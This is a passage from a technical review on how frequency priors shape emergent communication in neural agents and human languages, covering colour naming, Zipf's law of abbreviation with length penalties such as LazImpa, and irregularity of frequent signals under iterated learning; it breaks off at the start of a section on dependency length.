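Nobody has a record of how often speakers of these languages have needed to mention each colour, so researchers infer it, and different methods give different estimates. In *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) found that languages communicate warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and that foreground objects in photographs tend to have warmer colours than backgrounds. Assuming that people talk more about objects than backgrounds, they concluded that how often people need to mention colours shapes how languages name them.

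In *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) replicated the findings but questioned the explanation. They grouped the chips into artificial categories using only perceived similarity, and warm colours were again communicated more precisely. The prior from photographs also correlated with how far each colour is from grey (r = 0.49). Perception could therefore make warm colours both easier to name precisely and more common on objects, without communicative need affecting the names.

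Their own method works backwards from a language's words to the prior under which those words would convey the most information. At that prior, the need for a colour c satisfies

p(c) ∝ exp(−S(c)),

where S(c) is the listener's average surprise at learning that the colour was c, after hearing a word for it. Colours that the language communicates precisely thus get a high estimated need. Averaged over languages, this prior gives the highest need to a light and a dark colour, and under it the advantage of warm colours disappears.

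This method may be circular, because it assumes that words suit people's needs and then uses the resulting prior to explain the words. In the efficient-compression study, Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated the prior from some languages and tested it on others. This prevents the model from fitting the quirks of a single language, but it can't rule out a cause that all languages share, such as perception. The other 2018 paper partly addresses this problem. A prior inferred in the same way from the artificial categories fitted real languages poorly, with a correlation of 0.32 between the need for a colour and the precision that the theory predicts for it. The prior from photographs reached 0.83, which is some independent evidence for need, although the photograph prior failed to improve the predicted categories in the table above. Zaslavsky and colleagues suspect that photographs understate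 the need for black and white.

In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) reduced the circularity by using different data. Speakers in the survey had also picked the best example of each colour term, such as the reddest red. Twomey and colleagues assumed that this example is the average of the colours the term covers, weighted by need. For each language, they found the most even prior consistent with the examples and used it to predict which chips each term would cover, without using the chip-by-chip naming data. Their predictions were significantly better than those from a uniform prior in 84% of the 110 languages tested.

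Averaged across 130 languages, the estimated need varied 36-fold between colours and was highest for bright yellows and reds. Individual languages differed from this average almost as much as the average differed from a uniform prior. If these estimates are right, a single universal prior is a poor substitute for each community's own. Communities that lived near each other or in the same ecological region had slightly more similar needs, but sharing a language family made no significant difference.

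This is the best evidence of the three, but it still infers need from language and assumes that a language's basic colour terms are used about equally often. Twomey and colleagues found that the estimates changed little when term frequencies varied by a factor of up to 1.5, but under a Zipf distribution, the most common of just five terms would be five times as frequent as the rarest.

### Do neural agents divide common intents more finely?

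With artificial agents, the experimenter sets the prior and so does not need to infer it. The studies of colour naming have made little use of this advantage.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks on a discrimination game with one distractor. The sender had 1,024 words for 330 colours, but the lexicons that developed had a complexity of only 0.84 to 2.8 bits, whereas a separate word for every colour would take 8.4 bits. The lexicons were close to the information-bottleneck curve and within the human range. Even the best pairs fell 1 to 5 percentage points short of perfect accuracy, which they could have reached with more complex lexicons. When Chaabouni and colleagues made the messages less discrete, the lexicons became more complex and eventually inefficient. Signals can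 therefore be scarce in practice because of how agents learn to use a discrete channel, even when many are available.

The targets in these games were equally likely. Chaabouni and colleagues mention the hypothesis that communities name colours differently because they encounter them at different frequencies, but they had no data on this and varied the distance between target and distractor instead. As a check, they tried one unequal prior based on photographs and report that their results still held. This shows that efficiency doesn't depend on a uniform prior, but it doesn't show which colours gained or lost words.

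Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, used the prior that Zaslavsky and colleagues had inferred from naming data. They rewarded agents for success and for conveying the colour accurately, and gradually increased a penalty on complexity. The lexicons stayed close to the efficient limit and resembled human ones slightly more than the theoretically optimal lexicons did (a dissimilarity of 0.151 against 0.18). Since the prior stayed the same, the changes in the lexicons came from the penalty. The resemblance isn't fully independent evidence, because the prior already contained information about human colour names.

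Efficiency alone may not be enough to produce human-like categories. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) found that networks developed efficient, human-like colour names when they both communicated and passed their language on to new learners. Either process alone gave less clear results. A mismatch between a prior and human categories could therefore reflect how people learn languages rather than what they need to say.

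In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) moved from colours to objects in photographs. They trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights on success, informativeness and simplicity. The weighting that came closest to English put 98% on informativeness and produced a vocabulary that differed in size from the English one by about 22 words. For agents rewarded only for success, the difference was about 559 words. Object frequencies came from the photographs and didn't vary between conditions.

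The agents closest to English seemed to have extra words for objects that people call "woman", the most frequent category in the data, which fits the idea that common intents get finer distinctions. Gualdoni and colleagues allow that the data distribution may have contributed, but suggest that the extra words were for unusual-looking members of a category. An experimenter could separate these explanations by making another category the most frequent and checking whether that category gets the extra words instead.

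## Do frequent intents get the shorter or cheaper signals?

Even when there are enough signals for every intent, some signals may be longer than others, so a convention has to settle which intents get the short ones. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short. "The" and "have" are among the most common words in English, while "information" and "administration" are much rarer. This tendency is called Zipf's law of abbreviation, which is separate from his law about word frequencies. According to *A cultural evolutionary model for the law of abbreviation*, it has held in all of the hundreds of languages in which researchers have tested it.

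A skewed prior alone isn't enough to make artificial agents give frequent intents shorter signals. In the best-known experiment, the most common intents got the longest messages. This changed only when the agents were penalized for message length.

### The shortest possible code

Suppose the alphabet has three symbols, one of which is an end marker that must close every message. There is then one message of length 1 (the marker alone), two of length 2 and four of length 3. In general, an alphabet of a symbols allows (a − 1)^(l − 1) messages of length l. The aim is to minimise

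average length = Σ p(k) × (length of the message for intent k).

With the five-intent Zipf prior, the best code gives the most common intent the single message of length 1, the next two intents the messages of length 2, and the last two intents messages of length 3. Its average length is 1.76 symbols. Assigning the same five messages in the opposite order raises the average to 2.57. Under a uniform prior, every assignment of these messages averages 2.2.

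In the best code, more common intents never have longer messages than rarer ones. If intent i is more common than intent j but has a longer message, swapping their messages shortens the average message by (p(i) − p(j)) × (the difference in length). Only four of the 120 ways to assign these five messages reach the minimum average length, because only messages of equal length can be swapped without changing the average.

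The best code depends only on the order of the frequencies. It stays the same with a steeper prior (α = 2), where its average length is 1.39. It also stays the same with a very slight skew, but agents may not find it because they gain so little from doing so.

*Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) shows that the optimal message length grows roughly as the logarithm of an intent's frequency rank. An alphabet of 40 symbols, including the end marker, allows 1 message of length 1, 39 of length 2 and 1,521 of length 3, so none of a thousand intents needs a message longer than three symbols.

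A code can also follow the law of abbreviation without being optimised. Chaabouni and colleagues drew intents one at a time from a Zipf prior and gave each a string typed at random, rejecting any string already in use. Common intents tend to be drawn early, while the short strings are still free. With alphabets of up to ten symbols, the resulting codes follow the law, but their average message length is two to four times the minimum. So following the law is weak evidence that a code is efficient unless its average length is also close to the minimum.

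### Networks that give common intents the longest messages

Chaabouni and colleagues looked for the law in trained agents, using a reconstruction game with 1,000 intents and a Zipf prior. Both agents were LSTMs, neural networks that process a sequence one symbol at a time. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, and longer messages were not penalized. The table gives average lengths weighted by frequency.

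| Symbols in the alphabet | Shortest possible code | Random typing | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

For comparison, the thousand most common words of English have a weighted average length of 3.68.

With 5, 10 or 40 symbols, the most common intents had the longest messages. Chaabouni and colleagues call such a code "anti-efficient". To rule out chance, they shuffled the lengths among the intents 100,000 times, and practically no shuffle produced an average as long as the actual one. With 1,000 symbols, almost every message reached the maximum length, and length had no clear relation to frequency.

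The reversal is reliable but can be very small. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) trained the same kind of agents with 40 symbols. Messages averaged 29.6 symbols when every intent counted equally and 29.91 when weighted by frequency. More strikingly, nearly all messages were about ten times as long as necessary.

To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before training. Untrained senders did not favor long messages and behaved like the random typist. In untrained receivers, however, the long messages of trained senders produced internal states that were further apart on average than those produced by the shortest possible code or by human words. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart from the start, and nothing discouraged senders from using them.

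This explains why the messages are long, but does not fully explain why the most common intents get the longest ones. That is probably because common intents contribute most to the training signal, so any pressure towards distinctive messages affects them most. Chaabouni and colleagues did not test this separately.

The preference for long messages also appeared under a uniform prior, so it isn't a result of skew. The prior can affect only which intents get slightly longer messages.

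The results also describe only successful pairs. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed runs with an accuracy above 99%, on average 25 of the 48 in each configuration, and dropped configurations with three or fewer such runs. This could overstate typical message length if pairs with shorter messages failed more often. They may have, since the standard agents in Rita and colleagues' study became accurate only after their average message length passed about 25 symbols.

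Part of the messages' length may come from the training method. Researchers usually add a bonus for unpredictable choices so that the sender tries many messages. Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, point out that this bonus can also make the end marker less likely where a message would otherwise stop. When they made the bonus fade over the course of a message, messages became shorter, but only 7 of 16 runs succeeded, compared with all 16 under the usual bonus. Adding a penalty on messages over 30 symbols raised the number of successful runs to 11. Common intents still tended to get longer messages, so the bonus doesn't account for the reversal.

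### Making length costly

The simplest remedy is to add a fixed penalty of c per symbol to the training loss. Common intents incur this penalty more often, so shortening their messages reduces the loss more. Under the Zipf prior, removing one symbol from the message for the most common of 1,000 intents reduces the expected penalty a thousand times as much as removing one from the message for the rarest.

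Chaabouni and colleagues found that, with 40 symbols, a length penalty of c = 0.5 cut the average message length from 29.40 to 7.22. The code followed the law of abbreviation, with lengths rising over the 40 most common intents and then levelling off. With 1,000 symbols and c = 1, the code came close to the shortest possible. But as the penalty increased, training slowed and fewer runs succeeded, and above c = 1 the networks in that setting did not learn to communicate. A sender that shortens its messages before the receiver understands them can lose distinctions that the receiver needs.

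Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, offer another explanation of the penalty. A beta-VAE is a model trained to compress data into a code and reconstruct the data from it, with a second term in the training objective that keeps the code close to a default distribution. In the signalling game, the intent is the data and the message is the code. They showed that the game's usual training objective is equivalent to one with a hidden default under which every possible message is equally likely. This default favours long messages because most possible messages are long. With 40 symbols and a length limit of 30, about 97% of possible messages have the maximum length.

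A cost of c per symbol changes the default probability of length l to

P(l) ∝ exp((ln(a − 1) − c) × l).

Short messages are more likely than long ones only if c is greater than ln(a − 1), which is 3.66 for 40 symbols. Yet c = 0.5 was enough to produce the law in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment, so the formula can't be the whole explanation. A default that makes all messages equally likely adds the same constant to every message's score, so it can't favour long messages by itself. It matters only when combined with something like the bonus for unpredictable choices, which makes the sender spread its choices over the many long messages. Ueda and Taniguchi present their account as an additional interpretation and think the networks' biases probably matter too.

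They instead have the receiver learn how probable each message is, and they penalize the sender by −log P(message), where P is the receiver's learned estimate. With this penalty, they report a tendency towards the law for moderate alphabet sizes. Unlike a fixed penalty per symbol, this one depends on the convention itself, since messages that the sender uses often become more probable and are therefore penalized less.

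Penalties also shorten messages in discrimination games. In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (2020), Rodríguez Luna, Ponti and colleagues had a receiver pick the sender's image out of four. Each image showed one object with a particular shape, colour, size and position. Their "least effort" penalty was smaller when the sender was more confident about each symbol. Since the penalty adds up over the symbols, it also favours short messages.

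Without the penalty, messages always had the maximum length of 11, whether the objects were equally common or not. With it, they averaged 6.10 symbols for equally common objects and 7.04 for skewed ones, and accuracy stayed at 98%. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues also tried two games based on object constancy, the ability to recognise an object when its appearance changes. The sender and receiver saw the same object in different positions or at different brightness levels. Again, only the penalty shortened the messages.

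The longer average in the skewed game doesn't contradict the law. A separate network could recover the object's shape from 68% of messages in the skewed game and 53% in the ordinary game, so the extra symbols may have carried extra information. But Rodríguez Luna and colleagues report only average lengths, not the length for each object, so we can't tell whether common objects got the shorter messages. The skew was also mild for shapes, whose probabilities differed by at most 0.2.

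### Lazy senders and impatient receivers

The difficulty with a length penalty is that it can shorten messages before the agents understand each other. Rita and colleagues' system, LazImpa, addresses this by changing both agents. The "lazy" sender pays a cost per symbol that depends on the pair's current accuracy:

c = accuracy^45 / 10.

At 90% accuracy, c is about 0.0009, and at 99% it is about 0.064, more than 70 times as high. The sender can therefore try long messages at first and has to shorten them only once communication works.

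The "impatient" receiver guesses the intent after every symbol instead of waiting for the end, and training minimises the average error of all these guesses. This average tends to be higher the later the message identifies the intent. In a ten-symbol message, nine of the ten guesses are poor if only the last symbol identifies the intent, whereas all ten can be good if the first one does.

| Code, with 40 symbols | Average length, intents weighted equally | Average length, weighted by frequency |
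|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 29.91 |
| LazImpa | 5.49 | 3.78 |
| Four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 |
| Shortest possible | 2.96 | 2.29 |

LazImpa's messages follow the law and are nearly as short as human words. They are still longer than necessary, partly because they contain symbols that the receiver doesn't need.

Rita and colleagues identified the informative symbols by replacing one symbol at a time and checking whether the receiver's answer changed. In the standard agents' messages, only about 3.3 symbols affected the answer, all at the very end, and the rest were padding. With the padding removed, the standard code followed the law and was close to the shortest possible. So even the anti-efficient agents used fewer informative symbols for common intents, but the padding obscured this by making the complete messages as long as possible. In LazImpa, the informative symbols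 came first and made up 60% of a message.

In separate tests of the two changes, the impatient receiver alone was enough to produce the law. Messages were still long, at about 20 symbols, because nothing made the sender drop the symbols after the informative ones. The lazy sender alone had almost no effect. With an ordinary receiver, the information remained at the end of the message, so shortening messages lowered accuracy, which switched off the length penalty. Rita and colleagues conclude that agents need both changes to reach the efficiency of human languages. However, a change to the sender alone can also produce the law. Chaabouni and colleagues' fixed length penalty did so with an ordinary receiver, though less reliably.

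Rita and colleagues also trained LazImpa under a uniform prior, which helps separate the effect of frequency from that of the length penalty. Messages averaged 4.27 symbols under the uniform prior. Under the Zipf prior, they averaged 3.78 symbols when weighted by frequency and 5.49 when every intent counted equally. Skew seems to have shortened the messages for common intents and lengthened those for rare ones. The comparison rests on three runs per condition, and the difference in weighted length is not much larger than the variation between runs. But the direction is what one would expect if the penalty acts mainly on common intents.

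Taken with the earlier experiments, this suggests that a penalty makes messages short under either prior, while frequency determines which intents benefit most. Without a penalty, common intents didn't get the short messages, and even tended slightly towards longer ones.

### Can noise take the place of a penalty?

People don't face an explicit penalty per letter, so Ueda and Washio asked whether memory limits could have the same effect. In a game with 256 intents and 40 symbols, they modelled these limits by adding noise during training to the sender's internal state, the receiver's internal state, or the channel, where it replaced some symbols with random ones.

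The table shows the correlation between an intent's frequency and its message length. A positive number means that common intents tend to have longer messages, the opposite of what the law predicts.

| Source of noise | Correlation, from the weakest noise to the strongest |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Sender | 0.11, 0.11, 0.01 |
| Receiver | 0.27, 0.28, 0.27 |
| Channel | 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 |

Noise in the sender builds up as it writes, which implicitly penalizes length by making long messages hard to produce consistently. Noise in the receiver matters less because the end of a message is enough to identify the intent, even if the receiver has forgotten the beginning. Noise on the channel led to more redundancy because it makes repetition useful.

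Ueda and Washio suggest that noise in the sender is one of the factors behind Zipf's law of abbreviation, or at least moves codes towards it. Their figures support only the weaker claim. The strongest noise removed the tendency for frequent intents to get longer messages but didn't make them get shorter ones, and only 6 of 32 runs with that much noise succeeded.

### People under pressure to be quick and accurate

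Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, tested whether people follow the law for the reason Zipf gave, a compromise between accuracy and effort. They taught 124 online participants names for two plant-like alien objects. One appeared 24 times in training and the other 8 times. Each object had its own long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", but both shared the short name "zop". Each object's long and short names appeared equally often, so training itself didn't link frequency to length.

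Participants then played in pairs, taking turns to send a name. To send one, they held down the mouse button while its letters appeared one by one, 1.2 seconds apart. The fastest and most accurate pair would win a bonus. Three other conditions removed the pressure for accuracy, the pressure for speed, or both.

Each player sent 32 names, again 24 for the common object and 8 for the rare one. The following table shows what each strategy would achieve at 1.2 seconds per letter.

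| Strategy | Time spent sending | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long names for both objects | 269 seconds | 100% |
| Short name for the rare object only | 230 seconds | 100% |
| Short name for the common object only | 154 seconds | 100% |
| Short name for both objects | 115 seconds | 75% |

The first three strategies do equally well under pressure for accuracy alone. Pressure for speed alone favours the last, in which the partner can only guess the common object. Only the two pressures together favour a short name for the common object and a long one for the rare object. Kanwal and colleagues found that people chose names this way only under both pressures. When long names took no extra effort, people preferred them because they were clearer. Chaabouni and colleagues compare this preference to the behaviour of their networks.

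The experiment is good evidence that cost matters, because the same 3-to-1 frequencies had different effects in different conditions. It is weaker evidence of how such a convention begins, because the participants already knew languages that follow the law, mostly English, where "info" is short for "information". They also chose between supplied names, whereas the networks had to invent their own.

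Frequency may not be the best predictor of length either. *Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task* cites evidence that a word's length depends more closely on how predictable the word is in context. In Kanwal and colleagues' game, as in any game with a fixed prior and no other clues, frequency and predictability are the same, so these experiments can't separate their effects.

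The receiver's need to tell messages apart may also affect their length differently in people. *Word Forms Reflect Trade-Offs Between Speaker Effort and Robust Listener Recognition* argues that rare words need distinctive forms so that listeners can recognise them. If so, this pressure would widen the length gap between common and rare words in human languages. In the LSTM experiments, it seems to have lengthened every message, and those for common intents the most.

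### Language models that learn to be brief

People also shorten descriptions as they repeat them. Kanwal and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which "upsidedown martini glass in a wire stand" eventually became "martini". Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained AI models that process both text and images to shorten their descriptions in the same way, and found that the training had to reward both success and brevity.

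Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker model to describe one of four images so that a listener could pick it out. During training, the listener was another model. The speaker produced four descriptions of each target and learned to prefer the shortest one the listener understood over any that were longer or failed. In tests with people, descriptions became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, and success rose by about 15%. Over a game with abstract shapes, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

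Descriptions became 7% longer over a game when training rewarded success alone, and accuracy in tests with a simulated listener fell almost to chance when it rewarded brevity alone. LSTMs similarly used very long messages without a length penalty and failed to communicate when the penalty was too high. The models that wrote the descriptions already knew English, so the need for an incentive to be brief isn't limited to agents that invent a code from nothing.

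However, Vaduguru and colleagues didn't vary how often each intent came up. Every image was the target once in each block of four rounds, so the descriptions became shorter through repetition, not because some images were more common than others. The images also didn't have to compete for a short name, the way the two objects did for "zop", because English has plenty of short descriptions. A test of the law of abbreviation would have to make some images more common and some short names ambiguous. It would also have to compare images after the same number of mentions, because a common image has had more chances to acquire a short name by any given point in the game.

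## Are signals for frequent intents less regular than signals for rare ones?

Common words are often irregular as well as short. English forms most past tenses by adding "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". *Frequency & Compositionality in Emergent Communication* (Sevestre and Dupoux, 2025) charts the 19 most common verbs in *The Great Gatsby*, of which only "look", "want" and "turn" are regular.

Sevestre and Dupoux found a similar difference between common and rare intents in the signals of neural networks. Unexpectedly, a skewed prior made the signals for rare intents more regular than under a uniform prior, without making those for common intents less regular.

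### How an irregular signal survives

In *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2001) simulated a language passed from one generation of learners to the next. Each learner hears only part of the language, a limit called the learning bottleneck, and has to work out the remaining signals. A learner can rebuild a signal it has never heard if the signal follows a rule, but an irregular signal is lost as soon as one generation fails to hear it. According to *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014), repeated transmission through the bottleneck turns unstructured languages into compositional ones. Kirby's 2001 model doesn't reward agents for communicating successfully, so the structure comes from transmission alone.

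A skewed prior makes the bottleneck wide for common intents and narrow for rare ones. Suppose each learner hears n utterances and remembers every signal perfectly. An irregular signal for an intent of probability p then survives g generations with probability

(1 − (1 − p)^n)^g.

The table uses the five-intent prior, with ten utterances per learner.

| Intent | Chance that one learner hears it | Chance that an irregular signal survives ten generations |
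|---|---|---|
| Most common, Zipf prior | 99.7% | 97% |
| Any, uniform prior | 89% | 32% |
| Rarest, Zipf prior | 60% | 0.6% |

Kirby's simulation produced this pattern with a Zipf prior over 25 intents. The common ones kept irregular signals, which were also shorter.

Learners can regularize the signal for a rare intent even after hearing it. *The Relationship Between Frequency and Irregularity in the Evolution of Linguistic Structure* (Smith, Ashton and Sims-Williams, 2023) describes a 2007 model in which learners expect languages to be regular. Hearing an irregular signal many times overrides that expectation, but hearing it once or twice may not.

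In other models, frequent forms become less regular only if speakers have an added bias. Morgan and Levy (2016) studied pairs such as "bread and butter", whose order departs further from the general preferences of English the more often people use them. Standard models of transmission between generations didn't reproduce this relationship in the long run. It appeared once Morgan and Levy made the simulated speakers slightly exaggerate whichever order they already preferred, with the same bias at every frequency.

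### A million objects

To compare common and rare intents, we need a measure of regularity. The usual one is topographic similarity, which Sevestre and Dupoux take from Brighton and Kirby (2006), in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution*. It uses two distances for every pair of intents:

- The distance between the intents is the number of attributes on which they differ.
- The distance between their signals is the smallest number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one signal into the other.

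Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these distances. It is high when similar intents have similar signals and about 0 when signals are random.

Suppose the signals for a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square are ac, ad, bc and bd. The first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so the distance between two signals always matches the distance between their meanings, and topographic similarity is 1. If the two squares swap signals, it falls to −0.5, even though the second symbol still gives the shape. The measure depends on the overall arrangement of the signals, so a low value doesn't mean they contain no rules.

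Sevestre and Dupoux trained pairs of LSTMs on a reconstruction game with a million possible objects. Each object had six attributes with ten possible values each, and each attribute's value came from its own Zipf distribution. They compared objects whose values were all among the five most common for their attributes with objects whose values were all among the five rarest. Both groups contain 15,625 objects, but the first accounts for about 22% of rounds and the second for about 0.01%.

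In a second set of experiments, objects had three attributes, each with 100 possible values, which again gives a million objects. This time there were ten groups, ranging from objects with only the ten most common values to objects with only the ten rarest. The table gives approximate topographic similarities.

| Objects | Prior | Most common group | Rarer group or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 attributes, 10 values | Uniform | 0.28 | 0.29 |
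| 6 attributes, 10 values | Zipf | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 6 attributes, 10 values | Zipf, α = 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 3 attributes, 100 values | Uniform | 0.28–0.30 | 0.28–0.30 |
| 3 attributes, 100 values | Zipf | 0.35 | 0.39–0.42 |

Signals for common objects were significantly less regular than those for rare objects under the Zipf prior, but there was no significant difference under the uniform prior. Sevestre and Dupoux call this the irregular verbs phenomenon, but the comparison is only partly right. "Went" is an exception to a rule that most verbs follow, whereas here the signals for common objects were at least as regular as under a uniform prior. The difference arose because signals for rare objects became much more regular under the Zipf prior, though they were still far from perfectly compositional.

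Greater regularity didn't fully make up for rarity. As α rose from 0 to 1.5, the share of attribute values that the receiver got right fell from about 0.98 to 0.94 for rare objects, but stayed at about 0.99 for common ones. If errors on the six attributes were independent, 0.94 would mean that the receiver identified the whole object only about 69% of the time.

The gap was about the same size when Sevestre and Dupoux shortened the messages with the LazImpa method, so it isn't a side effect of shorter signals for common objects.

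### Is limited exposure the cause?

Sevestre and Dupoux conclude that signals for rare objects are more regular because agents seldom see those objects, and that frequency matters only because it determines exposure. Their main evidence comes from training agents for different lengths of time on the objects with three attributes.

| Training iterations | Accuracy, rarest to most common group | Topographic similarity across groups |
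|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 to about 0.6 | 0.28–0.30 |
| 250 | 0.83 to 0.99 | 0.35–0.45 |
| 1,200 | 0.95 to 1.0 | 0.30–0.40 |

The gap between the most common group and the others was clear at 250 iterations but had faded by 1,200, although the prior was the same, so frequency alone can't explain it. At 250 iterations, the sender had never seen 15% of the training objects and had seen more than half of them at most three times, so it could not have memorised a separate signal for each object. With longer training, agents saw more objects often enough to give them individual signals, and regularity declined.

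In most of these experiments, a new receiver replaced the old one at every iteration and had to learn the signals from scratch. The replacements limited how much each receiver saw and increased topographic similarity in every group. The gap between the most common group and the others also appeared without them.

The amount of exposure can't be the whole explanation either. There was no gap at 100 iterations, when exposure was most limited, presumably because the agents had hardly learned anything yet. Regularity also didn't increase steadily with rarity. At 250 iterations, it was about the same from the second most common group to the tenth, even though exposure differed widely. A calculation from the training settings shows that the sender had by then seen each training object about 6,000 times on average in the most common group, 70 times in the second and less than once in the tenth.

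This explanation does not easily account for the results under the uniform prior. With that prior, the sender would have seen each training object about 33 times, which is between the averages for the second and third groups under the Zipf prior (70 and 15). If exposure determined how regular signals were, topographic similarity should have been about the same in all three cases, but it was about 0.3 under the uniform prior and about 0.4 in those two groups.

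The objects agents see the rest of the time must therefore matter too. Sevestre and Dupoux suggest that common objects give agents enough practice to discover rules, while rare ones give them a reason to use those rules. That would explain why a mixture of common and rare objects produces more regularity than a million equally uncommon ones. A direct test would keep the prior uniform and vary how many of the objects agents see during training.

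Smith, Skarabela and Tamariz (2010), in *Exploring the Nature of a Systematicity bias*, taught 40 people invented words for 24 pictures of men and women doing everyday activities. Some words had a regular suffix for the person's gender, and others each had their own suffix. Everyone saw the whole language over 240 examples, so there was no explicit bottleneck. In the uniform condition, each picture appeared ten times. In the skewed condition, half the pictures appeared 18 times each and the other half twice each.

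Participants in the uniform condition remembered regular and irregular suffixes equally well. In the skewed condition, they remembered regular ones better and were worst at rare irregular ones. Smith and colleagues describe the skew as an "implicit bottleneck", since people could see an item and still not learn it. But participants replaced only 42 of 480 irregular suffixes with regular ones, and skew didn't significantly increase that number. The experiment is good evidence that people forget rare irregular forms, but weaker evidence that they replace them with regular ones.

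In the 2023 experiment by Smith, Ashton and Sims-Williams, such changes could build up over generations. It had 40 chains, each with five generations of two people. Each pair learned singular and plural names for six objects, then used them in a communication game, and one player's names became the next pair's training language. Every plural was irregular at the start. Three objects had a plural unrelated to the singular, just as "went" looks unrelated to "go", and the other three each added a different suffix. In half the chains, two of the objects appeared twice as often as the others during training, but not in the game.

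Plurals became more regular over the generations, but common objects whose plural was unrelated to the singular kept their irregular plurals longest. Unrelated plurals changed slowly at any frequency, and the additional effect of being common was only just significant (p = 0.044). Participants also learned unrelated plurals less accurately than plurals with a suffix, but the gap was smaller for common objects. The plurals of common objects weren't becoming shorter, so the experiment supports the explanation that frequency preserves irregular plurals by helping people learn them, rather than the explanation that frequent use wears words down.

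Common objects that started with a suffix became regular as quickly as rare ones, often because their own suffix became the rule. Of the 18 skewed chains that developed a clear majority suffix, 12 first used it on a common object. Frequency can therefore determine which form becomes the rule as well as preserve exceptions.

### Skewing whole intents or their parts

Sevestre and Dupoux made some attribute values common, which made some objects common. An experimenter can also assign frequencies to whole intents, regardless of their parts. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* and got very different results with each.

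In their model, intents and signals are strings of 16 bits, so there are 65,536 possible intents. Each pupil is a neural network that learns from 320 of its tutor's intent–signal pairs, about 0.5% of the language. It also practises turning intents into signals and back by itself. It then becomes the tutor for the next pupil. De Ponte and colleagues ran 30 chains of 50 generations in each condition and used three measures:

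- Compositionality is high when each bit of the signal consistently stands for one bit of the intent.
- Expressivity is the number of different signals in use, as a share of all possible signals.
- Stability is the share of all intents for which the pupil uses exactly the same signal as its tutor.

With a uniform prior, all three reached their maximum within about 20 generations. De Ponte and colleagues then ranked the whole intents in a random order and gave them Zipf probabilities. The language still became compositional and stable, but the signals for the most common intents took longer to follow the general rules. This agrees with Kirby's explanation, because a pupil meets the most common intents often enough to learn their signals as wholes.

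However, these irregular signals mostly disappeared by the end of the chains, just as the gap in Sevestre and Dupoux's experiment faded with training. Real languages keep some irregular verbs for centuries and also gain new ones, for example through sound changes like the one that gave "kept" its short vowel. A model with no source of new exceptions can show why common exceptions last longer, but not why a language always has some.

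The results changed when De Ponte and colleagues skewed the individual bits instead. The kth bit was 1 with probability 1/(2k), so the first bit was 1 half the time and the sixteenth 3% of the time. Stability stayed close to zero, while expressivity and compositionality fluctuated around 0.4. Pupils learned to signal the first few bits fairly consistently, but not the others.

Pupils see different evidence about the parts of an intent under the two priors. When the skew applies to whole intents, ranked in random order, each bit is still 1 in roughly half the examples. A pupil has therefore seen all the parts of an intent even if it has never seen that intent, and it can assemble the signal. When the skew applies to bits, the average example has fewer than two 1s, whereas an intent picked at random from the full set has eight on average. Most intents then contain several parts that the pupil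 has rarely seen.

The failure may look more complete than it was, because a signal counts towards stability only if the pupil reproduces all 16 bits exactly, and every intent has equal weight. A pupil that got each bit right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would reproduce only 19% of signals exactly. Weighting intents by frequency might give a better score, since the all-0s intent would account for about 14% of training examples.

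De Ponte and colleagues also tried cases in between, in which they divided the intents into chunks and skewed the patterns within each chunk.

| What follows the Zipf distribution | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole intents | Signals for the most common intents are the last to become regular |
| Chunks of 8 bits | Regularity is level at first, then falls as intents become rarer |
| Chunks of 1, 2 or 4 bits | Signals for the most common intents are the most regular |
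| Single bits, with probabilities that differ between positions | The language doesn't pass reliably between generations |

The third row seems to contradict Sevestre and Dupoux. An attribute with ten values in their experiment is much like a chunk of three or four bits, but their signals for common objects were the least regular.

The number of examples may partly explain the difference. In Sevestre and Dupoux's experiment with 100 values per attribute, even the rarest value appeared more than 30,000 times within 250 iterations, so agents knew the parts of a rare object well and were unfamiliar only with the combination. A pupil with 320 examples can't be nearly as familiar with rare parts. If this is right, rarity encourages regular signals only when the parts are familiar.

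The studies also measured regularity differently. Sevestre and Dupoux calculated topographic similarity within each group of objects, so a group could score well by following rules of its own. De Ponte and colleagues checked each signal against a single set of rules for the whole language. Applying both measures to the same languages would help show whether the results conflict.

### Skew in which words go together

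Skew can also apply to combinations of parts, since some nouns are far more likely than others to be the subject or object of a given verb. Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, taught neural agents small artificial languages, mainly to test whether the agents would come to place verbs close to their subjects and objects, as people tend to. The nouns that accompany each verb followed either a uniform distribution or a skewed one (α = 1.5).

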